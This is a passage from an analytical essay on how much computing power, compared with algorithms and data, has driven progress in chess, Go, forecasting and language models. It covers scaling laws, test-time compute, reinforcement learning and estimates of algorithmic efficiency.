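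### Five tasks over several decades

Thompson and his coauthors estimated how much computing power had contributed in practice to performance on five tasks. They collected records of each system's performance and the compute it used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. On such a line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance.

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019. The weather records come from the US government's forecasters, the protein records from a regular prediction contest, and the oil records from BP's exploratory offshore wells. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is based on game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.

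| Task | Measure | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% |

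In each task, exponential growth in compute came with roughly linear gains in performance. Weather forecasters' computing power, for example, grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

The evidence is better for some tasks than for others. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate compute. Two of the five systems were AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differed greatly in design as well as in compute. The oil figure is the least convincing. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth would have added more than 200 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The calculation works only because it also subtracts 14 points a year as the easier sites run out. These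 two large effects almost cancel out, so a small error in one makes a big difference to the other.

A correlation over time also can't show by itself that compute caused the improvement. Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' experiments for evidence of causation. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation that normally has to finish in an hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which they would hardly have done without seeing results.

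These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't justify giving it 88% of the credit in chess. The compute used by chess programs grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 88% of its variation. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, including the quality of the programs, would produce a similar correlation. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by writing that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

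Progress in Go was less steady. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many partly random games from a position and prefers the moves that win most often. A decade later, AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. New methods accompanied large increases in compute, so Go supports the middle claim only for methods that first had to be invented.

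None of these results measures general cognitive ability. Sixty years of extra compute made chess programs much better at chess but no better at forecasting the weather.

### Old programs on new computers

Grace tried to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of hardware. She collected records for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. She estimated that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or between a third and half of the total gain.

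Grace's estimates are rough. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and her noisy data were consistent with hardware providing half of that. Some optimization programs had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, but people had drawn attention to them because they had improved so much. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose 10,000-fold over two decades, and she couldn't tell how much of the gain came from hardware.

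A more direct method is to run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) did this with Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s that was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer. Hippke gave it about 200 times the compute and played it against Stockfish 13, a leading program of 2021. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none. From these results, Hippke estimated that Rebel's rating on the new computer was 2,689, a gain of 274 points. That was 23% of the gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one, and the other 77% came from better software.

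On Thompson and colleagues' line, 200 times the compute should add about 557 points, twice what Rebel gained. Newer programs seem to use extra compute better. In another of Hippke's tests, eight times the compute raised the rating of Stockfish 3, from 2013, by 189 points, close to the historical trend.

The share that goes to hardware also depends on which change comes first. In an earlier test, Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish could match Deep Blue on a home computer from 1994. Kasparov's rating was then a little over 2,800. Combining the two tests gives four approximate ratings:

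| | 1994 computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,800 | about 3,400 |

Replacing the computer first adds 274 points, and then replacing the program adds about 711, so hardware accounts for 28% of the gain. Replacing the program first adds about 385 points, and then replacing the computer adds 600, so hardware accounts for 61%. Both orders start with the same computer and program and end with the same replacements. The ratings come from different lists and slightly different machines, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order would matter even with perfect data because faster hardware adds more to a program that uses it well.

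Hippke's tests were informal, and many used very fast games. But they are better evidence about causes than a correlation across decades, because he varied the computer and the program separately.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) put the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer, well above Kasparov. If IBM's engineers had known how to write such a program, they could have beaten him that year without a supercomputer.

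The comparison relies on hindsight. Hippke's test used a gigabyte of memory, which almost no home computer had at the time. Stockfish's developers also found many of their improvements by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers. A programmer in 1994 with that much memory could have run the finished program but would have struggled to develop it. Part of the 77% that Hippke credits to software may therefore depend on the faster hardware that made those experiments possible, which is the kind of contribution the weak claim describes.

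In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what an overhang would mean for human-level AI. If the necessary hardware became affordable twenty years before the software was ready, and computing per dollar doubled every two years, the money that could first buy hardware for one copy of the program would eventually buy enough for 1,024. People could run a thousand copies almost immediately, or fewer copies much faster. If hardware were the bottleneck instead, the first program would need one of the most expensive computers in existence, and more copies would appear only as prices fell.

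Slow progress in software could therefore make the eventual change more sudden, which is a serious reply to people who are reassured by how hard the program is to write. This scenario is also a problem for Moravec's claim about pace, because in it hardware improves for twenty years without producing human-level AI.

In *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that people who predicted superintelligent machines were extrapolating from improvements in hardware that software had not matched. If anything, he thought, programs became slower and more bloated as processors became faster, and large programs remained brittle and hard to manage.

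Grace's records and the chess tests contradict Lanier on well-defined problems, where software has improved enormously. But he was mostly writing about large systems, whose faults are harder to measure. For example, a program can solve scheduling problems twice as fast every year and still crash when someone enters a date in the wrong format. Grace similarly says that her records probably overstate the progress that matters, because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones that people care about.

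### The choice of scale

Thorstad, the philosopher who disputes Chalmers's proportionality thesis, argues from the historical record that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he cites the five tasks that Thompson and colleagues studied and concludes that exponential growth in computing has produced linear improvement at best.

Thorstad also argues from transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He thinks many readers will find this implausible. He asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much, and why more of it would bring the powers people expect of superintelligent machines.

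This objection works against the strong claim and against calculations like Kurzweil's for 2045, which treat a billion times the computation as a billion times the intelligence. It is much weaker against the middle claim, which does not require intelligence to rise in proportion to compute. Most of those transistors also went into computers that ran spreadsheets, games and web browsers, and nobody expects better chips to make such programs intelligent.

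Another problem with the argument from performance is that "linear" depends on the unit of measurement. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point advantage means odds of 100 to 1. The 242 points that Thompson and colleagues report for ten times the compute therefore multiply the odds by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved exponentially, by about 24% a year, though the compute they used grew faster.

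Grace warned in 2013 that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another. For example, each doubling of a chess program's speed adds a fixed amount to its search depth but doubles the number of positions it examines.

The measures for the other three tasks have a similar problem. A match to a protein's real structure can't exceed 100, a success rate can't exceed 100%, and a forecasting error can't fall below zero. No system could improve exponentially on these scales for long, however intelligent it was. If each tenfold increase in compute kept cutting the error in three-day forecasts by 0.33°F, nine more would eliminate it, so even the linear trend has to end. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that do show exponential gains. The odds of winning at chess are one such measure, although it would be strange to say that a program was ten times as intelligent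 because its odds had risen tenfold.

The computer scientist Edward Felten made a related argument in 2018 on the Princeton CITP blog. Computers' chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Felten found this very plausible based on his knowledge of complexity theory, but said nobody could know for sure.

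His argument compares ratings, which are logarithmic, with computing power, which isn't. Grace suggests measuring output in the same units as input for questions about self-improvement. In chess, that means asking how much more compute an old program would need to match a new one. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, which came out eight years later. By this measure, the programmers' work had the same effect as doubling the compute roughly every 19 months. The straight line in chess ratings is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. The Stockfish result doesn't show that one is likely, though, because people designed the programs and their own intelligence didn't change.

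Moravec put chess programs at a rating of about 800 in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997, a roughly linear rise that took them from beginner to world champion in four decades. By 2021, the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any person had ever reached. Machines passed people despite diminishing returns because compute grew fast enough to make up for them. Diminishing returns still make further gains expensive, and Thompson and colleagues warn that if hardware stops getting cheaper, the next 242 points will cost ten times as much as the last 242.

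### The bitter lesson

The best-known interpretation of this history is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that make good use of computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. In chess, many researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by deep search. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wrote that building in human knowledge helped at first and was satisfying, but held progress back in the long run. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more compute.

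People can test this version of the middle claim because it specifies in advance which methods are suitable. The chess record only partly supports it. Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions, but grandmasters helped tune how it scored them. Pruning is a better example for Sutton because it contains no knowledge of chess and works in any similar game.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. Image recognition programs, for example, used convolutional networks, which researchers had designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network without this design would have to learn to do so from far more examples. People also had to choose the network's structure and collect and label the training data. Brooks added that computing on this scale used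 a great deal of energy and that Moore's law was slowing, so researchers could not count on more compute to replace good ideas.

Much of this is compatible with Sutton's history. A convolutional network has a little human knowledge built in and learns the rest. Sutton objected to the detailed knowledge that earlier researchers programmed by hand, such as rules for finding edges and shapes. Brooks is right that somebody has to design the general method, which the strong claim leaves out. His warning about hardware has held up less well as a prediction, because companies kept increasing their compute by spending much more money and building specialized chips.

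Many people now cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of training ever larger language models, as Albanie does in his case for more compute. Sutton himself is doubtful. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn by imitating what people say rather than from the results of their own actions. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, which is in limited supply. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

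His distinction is less clear in practice than in the interview. Developers now train models on text and then have them practice on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This second stage is a form of learning from experience. Even though Sutton and Albanie both think that methods that use more compute will win, they disagree about the most heavily funded method in the field.

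## Experiments that vary compute and hold the method fixed

Sutton and Albanie disagree about language models, but they have provided the closest thing to a controlled test of the middle claim. In chess, faster computers and better programs arrived together, but researchers can train language models using the same procedure with different amounts of compute and measure each model's errors on the same text. If the errors stop falling as compute grows, the middle claim is false for that method.

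A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure its error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over a text. A probability of 1/20 for the correct token gives a loss of about 3, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran this test on transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained them on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and tested them on pages kept out of the training. When the researchers divided compute well between the size of the model and the length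 of training, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. The formula held while compute grew about 100 million times. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

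Kaplan and colleagues found that the details of the transformer design mattered little. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. But an older design, the LSTM, made much less use of the earlier parts of a long passage than a transformer did. Their result supports the middle claim for transformers but gives no reason to think that any network would work as well.

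They also found that larger models need fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, explains. This matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, because extra compute made the models learn more efficiently, at least when predicting text.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually. Nobody can predict every word a stranger will write, so the loss can't fall to zero. Their formulas also conflicted beyond about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The researchers warned that these figures could be ten times too high or too low.

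### How to spend the compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must use less data.

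Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. They attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters and which developers normally lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they could have been.

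Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large. The table breaks each model's predicted loss into parts, using corrected constants that other researchers published in 2024. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with exam questions from 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
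| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher's developers had put too much of their compute into model size. By the same formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, and so about eight times Gopher's compute, to match Chinchilla's loss. How developers divide compute between model size and training data can therefore matter as much as a large increase in total compute.

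The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the way they split text into tokens, and the mix of training documents. They had only these two comparable large-scale runs.

The corrected constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot. They found that the original constants fitted the data badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that these errors occurred because their fitting software had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the best ratio is about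 20, which matches Chinchilla's.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the models' published sizes differed by up to 15.2% from sizes calculated from the networks' dimensions. The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter again held despite the discrepancy. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards, so many train small models for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

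### From prediction to ability

A lower loss is evidence of greater intelligence only if models with a lower loss also do better at tasks. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, it did worse on four of 62. This improvement is much broader than anything chess programs gained, but the tasks it did worse on included formal logic, college mathematics and mathematical induction.

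Kaplan and colleagues had warned that models' abilities might change suddenly even as their loss fell smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases that seemed to show this. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. LaMDA, another family of models, needed about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that small models lack them, large models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small ones.

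Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model with a 60% chance of getting each token right will produce a correct answer 0.6% of the time. With an 80% chance per token, it will do so 11% of the time, and with a 95% chance, 60% of the time. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared.

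Their explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. An accountant has no use for a sum with only nine of its ten digits right, so a model can become useful suddenly even if its underlying ability grows smoothly. The scoring also may not explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

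*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats such jumps as part of a general pattern. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability improves, flat while the test is far too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again once the test is too easy. On a typical curve, three equal improvements in ability might raise a score from 5% to 27%, 73% and then 95%. A forecaster who extends the trend from only the first two scores will badly underestimate the third, while extending it from only the last two will overestimate the next model's score.

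Predicting scores on particular tasks is therefore much harder than predicting loss. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts and found that task scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. This weakens forecasts of when particular abilities will arrive more than it weakens the middle claim, which gives no dates.

### Compute spent on each question

Developers can also use more compute after training. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while it works on a question. To vary it, researchers keep the trained model fixed and either let it write a longer chain of reasoning or have it answer many times and pick one answer.

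When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute. OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Reaching 93% took about 16 times as many attempts as reaching 83%.

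Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to identify the correct answer. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will be correct 65% of the time. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave one model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt, and with 250 attempts it produced a working fix for 56%, which tests that came with the software could identify. On mathematics problems without such a check, the researchers chose the most common answer, and accuracy stopped improving after roughly a hundred attempts.

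Longer reasoning also has limits. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. Its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, but the gains ended after about six extensions, and forcing it further could send it into repetitive loops. Later that year, Aryo Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse. In one, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question included irrelevant statistics. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the statistics.

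A preview version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 76% on Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles at one setting and 88% with 172 times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a person hired online would solve one of the puzzles for less than $5. A summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, quotes him as saying that the model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes.

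### Reinforcement learning

Models like o1 learn to reason at length in the second stage of training, when they practice on problems with checkable answers. Developers call this stage reinforcement learning because it makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. They can vary the amount of compute used in this stage separately from the amount used to train the model to predict text.

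In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare reinforcement learning compute with test-time compute. He found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute. In an essay version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he notes that AIME scores rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. These increases were feasible because developers had previously used so little compute on reinforcement learning, and Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon.

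Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that test-time compute is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it says the data on reinforcement learning are limited and suggests that developers have probably become more efficient at such training since o3. OpenAI's charts cover few models and mostly one contest, so Ord's ratio is best treated as a rough estimate for one company's methods at one time.

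Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They tested training recipes at several amounts of compute and found that each recipe's results rose along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling. Some changes to a recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. They could predict the results of a 100,000-hour run fairly well from its early part.

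This result is more informative about the middle claim than a straight line on a company's chart. More compute reliably improved the models up to a limit set by the method. A developer who has reached that limit needs a better method or a better starting model, because more hours of the same training will hardly help.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggested that training had mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model failed on every attempt. Epoch AI also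 holds that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that no amount of test-time compute would. Both findings could be right, since new abilities may appear only after longer training.

### A logarithm and two opinions of it

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, summarized the evidence in a blog post, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he mainly meant training compute, data and test-time compute. If he is right, raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds as much intelligence as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion.

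A month earlier, Ord had described the same kind of curve as a poor return on investment. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Since Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows so fast. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He argues that in most areas of life, people would expect to notice an improvement after using 70 times the resources.

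Both men describe the same curve. The table follows a model that starts with a loss of 6 as its developers add compute, according to the 2020 scaling law.

| Compute | Loss | Ord's accuracy | Altman's logarithm | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0 | 403 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 3 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 6 | 20 |

The last column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave someone as uncertain as the model. Multiplying compute by a million doubles accuracy by Ord's measure, adds six units by Altman's, and reduces the number of equally likely tokens from 403 to 20. As with chess ratings, the choice of unit determines how impressive the progress looks. If intelligence meant the negative logarithm of the loss, Altman's statement would follow exactly from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but he gives no reason to measure intelligence that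 way.

Ord's figures also depend on the level from which loss is measured. He told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is true of the total loss in the 2020 formula, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, much of that loss is a floor that no model can remove. With the corrected constants and the best split of compute between model size and data, ten times the compute removes about a third of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute. A floor would also produce the bend away from a straight line that Ord notes in the Chinchilla curve and takes as a sign of even worse returns. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could be a significant improvement in quality.

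Even if halving an error takes only 50 times the compute, Ord is right that returns diminish steeply. Whether that matters depends on what the gains are worth. In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose a model's value doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. After six increases, developers have spent a million times as much for 64 times the value. If its value instead grows 20-fold each time, they get 64 million times the value for the same money. If Altman is right, the multiplier itself would grow, but he doesn't measure it.

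Ord accepts that value might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that this could justify enormous spending, so the two men disagree less about the curve than their tone suggests. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader of Ord's work said that value is hard to measure. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long should be worth twice as much, which wouldn't justify more than doubling the cost. The reader found this too simple and asked for evidence on how value changes with ability. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that there may be thresholds. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, slow gains in accuracy might still be worth paying for.

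In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) gives another reason why steep diminishing returns have not stopped progress. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work, whose practical cost depends on how efficiently developers can turn hardware into that work. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between 5- and 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper compute makes the next improvement affordable, but that improvement still takes just as much compute. Part of the fall in price comes from changes of method.

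### Data and familiar tasks

Scaling experiments seldom vary compute alone, because runs with more compute usually use more training data too. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, so Chinchilla's improvement came largely from training on nearly five times as much text. By the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would have a loss of about 1.95, only slightly better than Chinchilla's. Data is therefore a third input alongside compute and algorithms, and without enough of it, extra compute can be almost useless.

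Developers may run short of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated the total stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality and repetition, at roughly 300 trillion tokens. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text was nearly as good as new text only for about four passes, after which the value of further repetition declined toward zero.

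With the right methods, compute can replace some data. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and asked how low they could get the loss with unlimited compute. Their best combination of larger models, stronger protection against memorizing, and averaging over several models matched the loss that standard training would reach with about five times the data. The experiment was small, and the gain required changes in method as well as more compute. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could also generate new training data by acting in simulations and in the real world.

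Training data also affects how much we can infer about general cognitive ability from a rising score. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as web pages. As compute grew, the loss on these other texts stayed higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at about the same rate. The gains therefore carried over to new kinds of writing, though these were still ordinary human text of the sort found on web pages. A scaling law fitted to such text can't predict how a model will do at a kind of problem that people have hardly written about.

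In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt examined how familiarity with a test affects scores. Newer models seemed to beat older ones that had used the same compute. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on questions like those in the tests, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. The sudden jumps in ability also became more gradual. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after this preparation, so compute had an effect of its own. But all of the models had now practiced for the test, and Chollet's definition is about how a system copes without such practice.

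## Separating algorithmic progress from hardware

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it as methods improve. Scaling experiments instead hold the method fixed and vary the compute.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI isolated algorithmic progress in image recognition by measuring how much compute it took to train a neural network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

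In 2024, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and estimated that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, it is hard to tell whether compute or methods improved their language models. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that the resulting error could be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

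The error ranges of published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on the MMLU exam questions than GPT-3 did in 2020, though both used about the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates from this simple comparison that efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year. Its best guess for all kinds of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

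### One scale for many tests

Most tests become too easy within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k · ln F + b

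C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the method.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. In the original LLaMA family, k was 0.18, so ten times the compute added about 0.41 to capability. They used that value to calculate b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by about 0.30 a year. Gaining 0.30 from compute alone would take about 5.3 times as much compute (exp(0.30 / 0.18)), so better methods had the same effect each year as a roughly fivefold increase in compute.

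The other two families give different answers. The table rounds the gains, as the paper does.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The result is sensitive to k because k affects it twice. If compute adds less capability, more of the observed improvement must come from better methods, and matching that improvement with hardware also takes more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. With the average k of 0.168, their central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50.

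The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. At the central estimate, slightly more than half of that came from something other than training compute, but this part, b, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. Because b covers everything that training compute doesn't explain, it includes the gains from better training data and from letting a model reason for longer, as well as from better algorithms. Longer reasoning also uses compute, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from hardware.

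The equation also uses the same k for every method, which implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues say this may be wrong, but they didn't have enough data to test it.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did test it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while trying to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer optimizers and better ways of encoding each token's position in a text. Most saved less than half the compute.

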